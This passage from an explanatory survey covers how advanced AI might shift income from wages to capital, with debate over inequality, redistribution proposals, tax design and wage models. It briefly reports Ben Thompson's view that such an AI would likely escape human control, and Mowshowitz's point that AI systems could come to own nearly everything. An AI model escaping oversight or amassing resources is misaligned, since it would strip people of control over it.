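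In the other scenario, people keep earning something, but capital grows without end and their pay becomes tiny by comparison. Investors build another machine only if its return covers the value that machines lose each year plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent. Each additional machine usually earns a little less than the one before. The capital stock stops growing once the return falls to the minimum investors require, so endless growth requires the return to stay above that minimum however many machines there are. A shortage of land or energy could be enough to bring the return down.

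Fast progress also raises the minimum a machine must earn. A machine may lose 5 percent of its value a year through wear, and could lose another 20 or 30 percent if next year's model is so much better that nobody wants to rent the old one. If a $100,000 robot loses 30 percent of its value a year and its owner needs another 3 percent as compensation for waiting, it must bring in $33,000 a year. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value annually. Albrecht thinks it more likely that, at least for a long time, the owners' share of income will reach 50, 60 or 70 percent and workers will still matter.

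Albrecht's point about obsolescence is less decisive than it seems. A chip loses value because newer chips do more for the same money, so each new dollar of savings also buys more computing. When machines can easily replace workers, cheaper machines raise the owners' share of income. Albrecht recognises that progress can raise or lower that share, but he does not estimate which effect is stronger.

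His distinction between 70 or 80 percent and 100 percent matters a great deal to people who live on wages. If workers start with 60 out of an output of 100, output must double for them to break even when the owners' share reaches 70 percent. At 80 percent it must triple, and at 99 percent it must grow sixtyfold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replies in *Dos Capital* (2026) that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. That is fair for the end state, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it, and he argues that the capital tax Trammell and Patel want would lower wages during that time.

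### Assumptions about people and property

In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, 2026), Ben Thompson finds it implausible that machines would learn to do everything people do while people still controlled them and the property law of 2025 still decided who owned what. He thinks it more realistic that such an AI would escape human control. If it did not, he would expect ideas about property to change as goods became abundant.

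Thompson also argues that worrying about inequality when everyone has plenty means assuming that people will go on envying each other. If they do, he says, they will also still want things made by humans, and he expects that demand to keep people in paid work.

This answers only part of the case, because a person with no wages and no shares is in trouble whether or not anyone is envious. Thompson replies that if robots can do every job, everyone can have everything. But robots that could feed everyone would do so only if their owners gave food away or governments paid for it. Trammell and Patel's argument also allows for some demand for human work. It requires only that buyers find the machine-made version close enough that they do not move their spending to the human-made one.

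Mowshowitz argues that the conclusion needs more assumptions than Trammell and Patel state. They explicitly assume a stable world in which fortunes pass to heirs, the rich earn higher returns, machines can replace all labour, and there is little redistribution. Mowshowitz adds that people must survive and thrive alongside the machines, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly in a world of minds far better than theirs. Governments and AI systems must also respect private property without limit, even when someone claims a galaxy. He agrees that if all of this holds, inequality grows without bound, and he calls the reasoning basic maths.

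He does not think it would hold. If AI systems could own property, those instructed to earn the highest returns would end up with nearly everything, and the heirs of today's rich would lose out along with everyone else. If AI systems couldn't own property, they would find it hard to trade at all. This is a serious objection to the prediction that particular families will hold most future wealth, but it doesn't suggest that people without capital would do any better.

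Mowshowitz also disagrees with Patel about what would be wrong with the outcome. Patel thinks inequality on this scale would be hard to justify even if everyone were rich. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies. He worries more about people with nothing to sell. He writes that even though prices would fall, anyone without enough capital would starve unless somebody gave them money. A very small tax would be enough to prevent that in such a rich economy.

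### Who chooses the technology

Trammell and Patel assume that machines will eventually replace workers, but Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue in *Power and Progress* that people choose what technology does, and that the powerful choose in their own interest. They use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that workers benefit automatically when output rises. Windmills made medieval farming more productive, but the aristocracy and clergy could compel peasants to work for them, so they kept the gains. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1794 enriched American slaveholders, and slavery intensified. In the early nineteenth century, power looms replaced English hand-weavers, and conditions worsened for those who went into the factories.

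Acemoglu and Johnson think productivity gains raise wages only when new technology creates tasks that make an extra worker worth hiring and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Both conditions held in the American car industry. Electrified factories needed welders, machine operators, engineers and clerks, and car workers organised, most famously in the United Auto Workers strike of 1937. They blame the widening pay gaps since about 1980 on weaker unions and on companies that used computers mainly to automate work.

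The windmill and the cotton gin do not test the market argument, because serfs and enslaved people could not leave for an employer who paid more. The looms and the car factories are better tests. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, thinks the historical examples in Acemoglu and Johnson's book do not support its story of misguided technologists. He also finds little support for its central claim that society can steer inventors toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy, whose cost fell sharply after public pressure and government support. That is good evidence that governments can speed up a technology they have chosen. Choosing is harder with AI, because the same model can help an accountant or replace one, while an official can easily tell a solar panel from a coal plant.

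Acemoglu and Johnson forecast that AI would bring what they call so-so automation, which displaces workers without doing the job much better. Their standard example is the self-checkout machine, which hands the cashier's work to the customer. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts this. He cites productivity gains of up to 50 percent for programmers, and argues that firms reorganise around AI only when the benefit is large. He also sees no evidence that firms undervalue experienced staff, and notes that hospitals wanted more radiologists years after AI experts had predicted the end of the profession. Events since then favour Gans on productivity, since AI agents can now finish a day's programming by themselves.

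The argument about power does not depend on that forecast. Automation that works very well gives firms more reason to replace people, and the workers who remain can bargain only as long as the firm needs them. Trammell and Patel doubt that steering could work for ever. If output keeps growing and workers keep a fixed share of it, wages must rise without limit, and eventually even very expensive machines will be cheaper than people. This is a strong objection to any plan to keep human labour essential permanently. But Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is about the next few decades, and the objection leaves open how much governments and unions could achieve in that time.

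### Spending that employs few people

Paul Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates and so discourages other investment. This could happen even if AI replaced nobody. Higher rates barely affect companies buying chips, which lose their value within a few years, but they do affect housebuilders. Since the beginning of 2023, American investment in computing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP while all other business investment has fallen. Both rose during the technology boom of the 1990s because foreigners were investing heavily in the United States, but Krugman sees no such inflow now.

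Data centres also employ very few people. A typical large one costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 workers. Elsewhere in the American economy there is about $700,000 of buildings and equipment per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman estimates that the more than $10 trillion the largest companies may spend on data centres through 2032 will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. He expects the weaker demand for workers to slow wage growth, and possibly reduce real wages, rather than raise unemployment by ten million. In June he was still sceptical that AI would do workers much harm.

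The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, and the ten million figure is at best a rough upper estimate. It uses the average amount of capital per job, but a factory owner who invests may buy better machines for existing staff instead of hiring. Chips also wear out or become obsolete so quickly that much of the $10 trillion will replace earlier purchases. And the fall in other investment shows crowding out only if AI spending caused the rise in interest rates, which government borrowing can also push up.

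Krugman also argues, in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), that a shift from wages to profits is worse than a simple contest between workers and capitalists would suggest, because most of the extra income goes to a small group of very rich people, who can use it to gain political power. Paul Graham, who made his money investing in start-ups, used to deny that technology billionaires did this. In a remark Mowshowitz quotes, Graham says he can no longer deny it, though he thinks it is still rare.

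If Krugman is right, concentrated wealth threatens the more cautious versions of the claim about markets, which rely on governments to keep paying pensions and benefits or to start sharing the gains. The rich could use their influence to cut the taxes that fund these payments. Workers can now respond by striking as well as voting. Full automation would make strikes ineffective, and people disagree about how much influence votes would still have. Trammell and Patel think that with some imagination a society could keep power widely spread even after most people's labour had lost its value. Mowshowitz expects voters to lose control once neither the economy nor the army needs them, and says that anything they then received would be charity.

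## The case for free markets with planned sharing

Some of the people who most expect AI to replace workers want governments to let firms build and sell it under few special rules, and then spread the proceeds through taxes, payments or public ownership. They accept much of Trammell and Patel's account of where the income would go, but think governments can redirect it without holding back the technology.

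### The proposals

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, makes a version of this case in Khosla Ventures' *AI*, an essay from about 2024. He expects AI to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs within 25 years, and he accepts that this would lower wages and widen the gap between rich and poor. He still opposes slowing the technology or regulating it aggressively, mainly because he fears China would get ahead, though he would eventually require features such as off switches. He argues that if growth rose from 2 percent a year to 5, governments could build up "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund and in time pay everyone a basic income.

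His tax plan of March 2026 is more specific. According to *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Khosla would tax capital gains (profits from selling assets) at the same rates as wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning less than $100,000 a year from federal income tax. This would help middle earners most, because many of the poorest Americans already owe no federal income tax and people without an income would gain nothing from the exemption.

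In April 2026, OpenAI released its own ideas, which it calls "early and exploratory", in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* gives the details. A public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Governments would raise taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on companies' lasting profits from AI and on automated labour. Unemployment benefits and cash aid would expand automatically when the job market got bad enough and shrink again when it recovered. Compulsory audits would cover only a few companies and their most advanced models. OpenAI does not specify a corporate tax rate or who would pay into the fund. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper. The company would benefit from a debate that starts from light regulation and moves straight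 to sharing the gains.

In June, its competitor Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework whose proposals depend on the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, Anthropic would give every American an investment account, funded partly with shares in AI companies, and top up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one. It would also deregulate by making licensed occupations easier to enter. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and cover basic needs for people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, governments would need new revenue. Anthropic lists possible sources, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. It says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them but is willing to pay its "fair share".

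Anthropic also departs from light regulation if unemployment reaches 10 percent. It would then support limits on how fast firms replace workers, as long as they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others.

### How large the transfer would have to be

The cost of sharing depends on how fast the economy grows as well as on how much of it workers lose. Suppose the labour share is x today and output per person would grow at a rate g without AI and a with it. After T years without AI, workers would receive x(1 + g)^T for each unit of today's output. With AI they receive s(1 + a)^T, where s is the new labour share. Setting the two equal gives the share at which workers as a group do exactly as well as they would have done without AI:

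s = x × ((1 + g) / (1 + a))^T

If the labour share starts at 60 percent and output would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, the break-even share after ten years is 45 percent when AI raises growth to 5 percent, and 28 percent when it raises growth to 10 percent. After 20 years of 10 percent growth, it is 13 percent. This is a demanding test because it compares workers' pay with what they would have earned by then without AI. To match today's pay after ten years of 5 percent growth, workers would need only a 37 percent share.

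Alex Tabarrok applies this arithmetic to three forecasts in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (September 2026). If workers receive less than the break-even share, a transfer equal to the shortfall would make up their loss.

| Forecast for the next ten years | Growth a year | Labour share at the end | Transfer, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks (following Acemoglu) | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
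| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income (following Amodei) | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

Tabarrok finds the last row surprising. Workers would lose most of their share, yet the transfer would be about equal to current US spending on Social Security. Output per person would be 2.6 times today's, and owners would still have more than four times their present income after paying the transfer.

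That result requires fast growth to come at the same time as the displacement. Tabarrok grants that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share collapses while growth stays ordinary. If growth rose only to 3 percent and the labour share fell to 40 percent, the break-even share would be 54 percent and the transfer 14 percent of GDP. The so-so automation that Acemoglu and Johnson describe would push an economy toward this outcome, because it replaces workers without making production much cheaper.

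Like the argument from comparative advantage, the formula also leaves out people who have no wages to lose.

### The accountant and the nurse

Tabarrok also concedes that particular occupations can suffer large losses even when total labour income holds up. The sharpest dispute is over office and professional workers. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that Anthropic's economics team modelled an extreme scenario in which AI makes GDP 32.4 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, while the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. Total labour income barely changes, since 0.452 × 1.324 is almost exactly 0.60, but people in cognitive occupations lose income while others gain. Restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP, and the Anthropic team argues that compensation on this scale for technological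 change has no precedent.

If total labor income hardly changes, other occupations must gain roughly as much as the cognitive ones lose. Governments could therefore fund compensation by taxing the workers who gained as well as owners, but few would want to tax nurses to compensate accountants.

Tabarrok thinks the 9 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, for three reasons. One is that much of the adjustment happens without anyone changing careers, as older accountants retire and young people train as nurses rather than accountants. He admits that this would do little by 2030 but expects it to matter over ten years. It would not help a 45-year-old accountant with 20 years left to work.

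Tabarrok would also compensate workers by taxing consumption instead of wages. Workers pay all of a wage tax, but if they do 45 percent of the country's spending, they pay only 45 percent of a consumption tax. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP from wages to consumption would therefore leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue. American payroll taxes alone come to about 6 percent of GDP, so a shift of that size is possible. But the 45 percent is a long-run figure. Owners tend to save more of their income than workers do, so workers may do more of the spending at first. If they did 60 percent of it, the gain would be 2 percent of GDP. The tax cut would also go to everyone with a wage, including the nurses whose pay had risen, while a laid-off accountant would get none of it and pay higher prices. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed people would still need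 payments.

His remaining argument is that governments have paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain once paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Both are well short of 9 percent a year. The British case is also an awkward precedent, because the money went to people with influence in Parliament and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Public pensions are better evidence, since several European countries spend more than 9 percent of GDP on them every year, though those systems took decades to build.

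The 9 percent is also more than Anthropic's policy framework would require. When displacement lasts for years, the framework would let benefits gradually move toward a common floor instead of tracking past earnings. Guaranteeing every former accountant a decent income would cost a government much less than replacing an accountant's salary.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show how quickly the revenue from taxing wages could shrink. Korinek also belongs to Anthropic's economics team. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

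(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where 1 − α is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when the labour share is 20. All American taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP.

Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to a consumption tax. With a 25 percent tax on all purchases, $125 buys $100 worth of goods, the same as if the $125 had been taxed at 20 percent. A steady consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the wealth people already hold. It doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend the money now or in ten years. To raise all American tax revenue this way, the rate would have to be about 37.5 percent.

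Poor households spend nearly everything they receive, so the tax on its own would take the largest share of their income. Equal payments to every household reverse that. Suppose the rate is 25 percent and each household receives $8,000 a year. A household that buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $3,000 ahead, while one that buys $200,000 worth pays $50,000 and comes out $42,000 behind.

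Very high consumption tax rates would drive people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. Owners who reinvest almost all their income pay almost nothing until they spend it, so the tax leaves large fortunes mostly intact, and any political influence that comes with them. It also does little for a poor country whose residents own none of the AI. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI subscriptions and robot services at the point of sale, but the buyers there are the people the government is trying to help.

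### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want to tax capital directly. Albrecht objects that this would lower wages during the decades before machines can do everything. That objection depends on what return investors require.

Suppose investors want 5 percent a year after tax and machines lose 5 percent of their value each year. Without a tax, a machine must earn 10 percent of its price each year. If the government takes 20 percent of the return, investors need 6.25 percent before tax to keep 5 percent, so the machine must earn 11.25 percent. Firms stop buying machines that earn less than that, and workers end up with less equipment. The table gives the long-run result in a standard model where owners receive 40 percent of output.

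| | No tax | 20 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Value of machines | 400 | 329 |
| Output | 100 | 92.4 |
| Wages | 60 | 55.5 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 4.1 |
| Wages plus tax revenue | 60 | 59.6 |

Taxing the ordinary return on capital leaves workers slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood prove a more general version. In their model, a government that taxes this return can always switch to taxing consumption and make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

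The example assumes that savers would never accept a return below 5 percent. If they kept saving at 4 percent, they would bear more of the tax. Economists disagree about how much weight to give such models, and Korinek and Lockwood note that Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommend taxing capital income without exempting the ordinary return.

The example also assumes that machines make workers more productive. Taxing ordinary tractors lowers the driver's pay, but taxing driverless tractors makes the machines that compete with the driver more expensive. In the comparative-advantage example, a tax that raised the rental price of an AI-hour would raise both the limit on the cook's wage and the price of whatever the AI makes. The cook would therefore gain mainly when paying for things that AI can't make more of, such as a room.

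When labour no longer matters to production, there are no wages left for a tax on capital to reduce. The tax can still slow growth, which would leave less for owners and for anyone who later depends on transfers. Korinek and Lockwood would still prefer to tax consumption, but they would add a tax on capital if evasion or other practical problems limited how high the consumption tax could go.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly if AI systems, or owners who already had all they wanted to buy, absorbed most of what the economy produced, because a consumption tax would then miss most of the output. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking less now leaves more to take later. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, including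 the year's growth, so if machines worth $100 grow to $120 in a year, it takes $4.80, about a quarter of the gain. When they assume that people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Albrecht's objection and Trammell and Patel's proposal are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, because they apply to different periods. This is hard to act on in practice, because nobody knows when one period will give way to the other.

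Taxing profits above the minimum that investors need does less harm at any stage. If an AI company needs $105 back to justify investing $100 and it gets $130, a tax on most of the extra $25 leaves the investment worthwhile. But it is hard to tell such profits from the lucky wins that make up for investors' losses elsewhere. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten start-ups, nine fail, and the tenth returns $110 million. The winner's profit covers the losses on the other nine and leaves investors only $10 million ahead, so a government that took most of it would discourage them from backing any of the ten.

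### Sharing ownership and paying everyone

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares these measures with a baseline in which the government does nothing. As long as production still needs people for some essential tasks, inequality in the baseline rises and then falls back toward its earlier level, because scarce human work remains well paid. Once AI can do everything, incomes in the baseline become as unequal as ownership, as Trammell and Patel predict.

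Companies can copy software almost for free but have to build each chip and robot. With full automation, hardware is therefore the bottleneck, so its owners receive nearly all the income and the share going to AI software shrinks toward zero. A tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) could reduce inequality at first, but in the long run there would be very little to tax. A capital tax that funds a universal payment would continue to reduce inequality, as would universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. Consumption, land and energy taxes also help, though less reliably.

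This ranking differs from Korinek and Lockwood's because the framework mostly leaves out how people respond to taxes, so it shows almost no harm from a tax that discourages investment. The framework also measures only inequality. If one person has nothing, another has $100,000 and the government gives each of them $10,000, the gap between them is still $100,000. The paper therefore counts a universal payment as neutral until it considers who pays for it, even though the poorer person now has $10,000 instead of nothing.

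The paper also considers selling permits to build robots or AI chips and paying the revenue out as a citizens' dividend. Companies would have to buy the permits before building anything, so this tax would be harder to evade than most. But the scheme requires the government to cap how many robots and chips companies may produce, which is far from light regulation.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits alone to fund a universal payment of 11 percent of GDP, or roughly $9,700 a year for each person in an American economy of about $30 trillion. If the government took 15 percent of the income from AI capital, as the paper assumes it does now, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. If the government took 33 percent, AI would need to be only half that productive.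 The calculation is cautious in assuming that AI creates no new jobs, but it also assumes that owners would keep investing at the same rate when the government took more than twice as much.

A public fund could provide some of the money without a new tax. OpenAI has reportedly offered between 1 and 5 percent of its shares to start one (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $850 billion, so 5 percent is worth about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would receive $5 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a stake of half the company, which would pay each person $50 a year. Stan adds that President Trump also favours a public stake, but that no legal mechanism for one exists. A government that owned half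 of an AI company could direct it without passing any regulation, so Sanders's version would fit with light regulation only if the shares carried no votes.

These sums are tiny, but the fund would grow if AI did. If OpenAI became a hundred times more valuable, the 5 percent stake would be worth $12,500 per person and pay $500 a year. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public funds and broad share ownership as insurance because they pay most in the future where people would need the money most. Futurism objects that a fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. OpenAI proposes spreading the investments across the wider economy, which partly answers this objection. The stake on offer is still far too small to replace anyone's wages without contributions from many other companies or the government.

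Individual accounts have a different weakness, which is that people could spend them early. Anthropic would let people draw on theirs for retraining or moving house. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that universal basic capital stops reducing inequality if people can transfer their holdings. Households with no other savings are the most likely to empty their accounts, and they would then own nothing when they most needed it.

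### Would the winners agree to pay?

Every version of planned sharing requires governments to collect money from the people who gain most. Khosla is confident they can. He writes that "Western capitalism is by permission of democracy," and he expects abundance to make people more generous.

Attempts to tax the very rich have been less encouraging so far. Lichtenberg reports that Andreessen backed Donald Trump after President Biden floated a tax on unrealised gains (increases in the value of assets that people have not yet sold) in 2024. When campaigners in California proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on residents worth more than $1 billion, some estimates suggested that over $1 trillion of billionaires' wealth had left the state before any vote. Even Khosla, one of the best-known supporters of sharing the gains, is fighting this tax, the most concrete proposal near him. He says it would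 permanently damage California's tax base and that reform should be federal. He has a point, since moving from California to Texas is easy and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The reported offer of shares is some evidence against this view, because a company that only wanted good publicity would not need to give away equity. But the offer is for at most 5 percent, and the company could withdraw it.

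Pensions are the best evidence for Khosla's optimism. Retired people can't strike, yet rich democracies pay them large sums every year, partly because they vote. But most workers who fund pensions expect to receive one, and the owners of AI would have no such reason to support a basic income. Its recipients would be most of the electorate, which should make the vote easier to win. Collecting the money would be harder, because the few people paying would have strong reasons to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for payments that grew more slowly than the economy.

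Keeping some human work in the economy wouldn't necessarily preserve workers' influence. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that labour's share of income could settle below 5 percent, or stay higher only because of a few highly paid entertainers. In either case, nearly everyone would have as little economic leverage as if that share were zero.

This is an argument for acting while most people still have work that firms need. Opponents think it is too early. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, expects most displaced workers to find new occupations and advises against changing the tax base on the assumption that they won't. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, which favours low rates and broad tax bases, agree. They argue that special taxes on tokens or computing would penalise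 firms for adopting useful technology. They also warn against benefits only for people who lose their jobs to AI, and would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. America already has a scheme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but few of those who qualify use it, partly because it is hard to prove what caused a particular layoff.

They are right about special benefits, and Anthropic's framework also relies on ordinary unemployment insurance. Their case against acting early is weaker for a broad public fund. If AI disappoints, the public still owns the fund's investments, whereas a country that waits until wages have collapsed would have to buy in at much higher prices or take the shares from owners who had become far more powerful. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) call the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects highly uncertain in *How Might Fiscal Policy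 Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* That uncertainty favours measures that cost little if the predictions are wrong.

A government could also pass a law now to raise payments automatically if the labour share falls. Anthropic uses unemployment as its main trigger, but it recognises that people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse, so a trigger based on unemployment alone could act too late. A later parliament could repeal such a law more easily than it could confiscate shares that people already held.

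Voters in poor countries have the least say. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, and most of the countries where the rest live have no large AI companies to tax. Their governments could charge foreign companies according to their local sales. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* mentions this idea as a way to stop firms from escaping by moving abroad. It would give a large market such as India some bargaining power. A small, poor country could raise very little this way, because its people buy very little, and it would depend on the generosity of voters elsewhere.

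## Would wages rise or fall as machines take over work?

How much sharing people would need depends on what happens to their pay. In some economic models, AI raises the average wage by 30 percent within a few years, while in others a day's pay eventually no longer covers a day's food. Most of these models represent work in the same way but differ in a few assumptions.

### Work as a set of tasks

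The task model treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, taking a patient's history or driving a van. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and firms use whichever costs less. A claims clerk who earns $30 an hour and handles six claims an hour costs an insurer $5 a claim. If an AI system can handle a claim for $4, the insurer switches to AI. If clerks would work for $18 an hour, a claim would cost $3 and the insurer would keep them. Lower wages therefore slow automation, so many versions of the model predict lower pay rather than permanent mass unemployment.

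Suppose insurers pay clerks $100 million a year and AI takes over all of their work. The clerks lose $100 million in pay whatever the AI costs. If it costs $95 million to run, customers save only $5 million. If it costs $10 million, they save $90 million and spend it on other things, many of which people still make. The lost pay is the displacement effect, and the extra demand for other workers is the productivity effect. Workers as a group therefore do better when a machine costs far less than the people it replaces than when it costs only slightly less. AI may also create new tasks for people, such as reviewing the claims it rejects.

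*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless firms can replace labour with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are based on earlier machines, which needed people to run them, so they are good evidence about AI as a tool but weak evidence about AI that does a whole job.

### A smaller share of a larger output

A fall in the labour share lowers pay only if output per hour doesn't rise enough to make up for it. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that output per hour has risen more than enough in rich countries. Assuming that firms compete and that doubling every input doubles output, they prove that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the actual share is above that level, automation can raise wages while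 shrinking workers' share.

A simple formula shows how. If output is K^(1−s) × L^s, where s is the labour share, then

wage = s × k^(1−s)

where k is capital divided by labour. When k is 10, the wage is 1.51 at a labour share of 60 percent, 1.60 at 45 percent and 1.26 at 20 percent. Pay rises as the share falls to about 43 percent and then drops.

The value of k depends on the units used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik divide the capital stock, in constant dollars or euros, by the hours people work in a year. Their American results imply a k of roughly 200, which would put the peak near a labour share of 19 percent. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would make k about 0.2.

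| Labour share | Wage when k = 0.2 | Wage when k = 10 | Wage when k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 | 1.51 | 5.00 |
| 45% | 0.19 | 1.60 | 8.29 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 1.26 | 13.86 |

In the same economy, a falling labour share cuts wages in the left column and nearly triples them in the right. The formula assumes that one unit of capital can do as much of a newly automated task as a person does in an hour. If that took $1 worth of machinery, automation would raise wages a great deal, but if it took $1,000 worth, no firm would automate. Firms start to automate as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than a person, so the saving on each new task may be much smaller than the right-hand column implies.

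Autor and Kausik fit a more flexible formula than this one to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries. They conclude that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve, with the smallest effect in Italy and the largest in Denmark. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share (from 60 to 59.4, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly after 1995, and they estimate that this held wages back.

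These estimates also measure capital per hour in dollars or euros, so the reported margin of error, which is very small for the United States, understates the uncertainty. Autor and Kausik also note limits to their result. It concerns the average wage, so some workers can lose while the average rises. It also assumes competition. If the labour share falls because a few firms have gained the power to charge more, wages fall. Google, among other funders, has supported Autor's research.

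### Why the average wage might not fall

Caselli and Manning (2019) show in *Robot arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises the average wage if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data. They also find that new technology is unlikely to lower all workers' wages at once.

The reason is easiest to see in a town that contains every trade. Its workers produce goods worth $80 million a year. Equipment costs $20 million, and the workers earn the other $60 million. After AI arrives, they could go on working in the old way. If the equipment still costs $20 million, they can still earn $60 million, so no employer can attract them all for less. If the equipment costs $35 million because AI companies want the same steel, buildings and electricity, the old way of working leaves them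 only $45 million.

This protects workers as a group but not claims clerks, because AI lowers the price of handling a claim and the clerks have no other skills to sell.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, express the same idea as a sum. When workers receive 60 percent of income and owners 40 percent, small changes satisfy

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital = gain in productivity

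If AI makes the economy 3 percent more productive and the rental price of capital does not change, wages rise by 5 percent. If the rental price rises by 7.5 percent, owners of capital get the whole gain and wages do not change. If it rises by 10 percent, wages fall by about 1.7 percent.

In the long run, higher returns encourage people to build more machines, which pushes the rental price back down. Many economists therefore expect workers to gain in the end, even if owners gain first. Full automation makes this less certain. Trammell and Patel argue that owners might then keep adding robots without lowering the return on each one. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) ties interest rates in such an economy to how fast its stock of machines grows. Returns would then stay high as long as growth did, and the town's equipment would stay expensive.

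### Rising wages, then a sudden fall

In a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says that automation will probably raise wages until it reaches some threshold, after which they will suddenly collapse. For example, an economy might have 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 900 more. It makes a single product, and each unit is worth $1,000 and takes one hour of each of 100 tasks.

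| Tasks machines can do | Products an hour | Hourly wage | Owners' hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 | $0 |
| 50 | 2 | $20 | $0 |
| 80 | 5 | $50 | $0 |
| 95 | 10 | $10 | $9,000 |
| 100 | 10 | $10 | $9,000 |

When machines can do 80 of the tasks, the 100 workers share the other 20, so the economy can make five products an hour. It has more machines than it can use, so nobody pays to rent one and workers receive the whole $5,000. Once machines can do more than 90 tasks, so few are left for people that some workers have to do automated tasks alongside the machines. An extra worker then adds exactly as much output as an extra machine and earns the same, so pay drops from nearly $100 an hour to $10, which is what people would earn if there were no machines.

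The wage collapses while there are still tasks that only people can do. Output doesn't fall, so the collapse couldn't be predicted from economic growth figures. Building more machines only delays it. With machines equal to 1,900 workers, the wage would still fall to $10 when machines could do 95 tasks.

The example exaggerates how fast wages would fall, because it assumes that buyers can't substitute one task for another. If they could make do with fewer of the tasks that only people can do, wages would peak lower and decline more gradually. Either way, several decades of rising pay under partial automation would be poor evidence of what happens to pay when machines can do nearly everything.

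### Pay tied to the cost of computing

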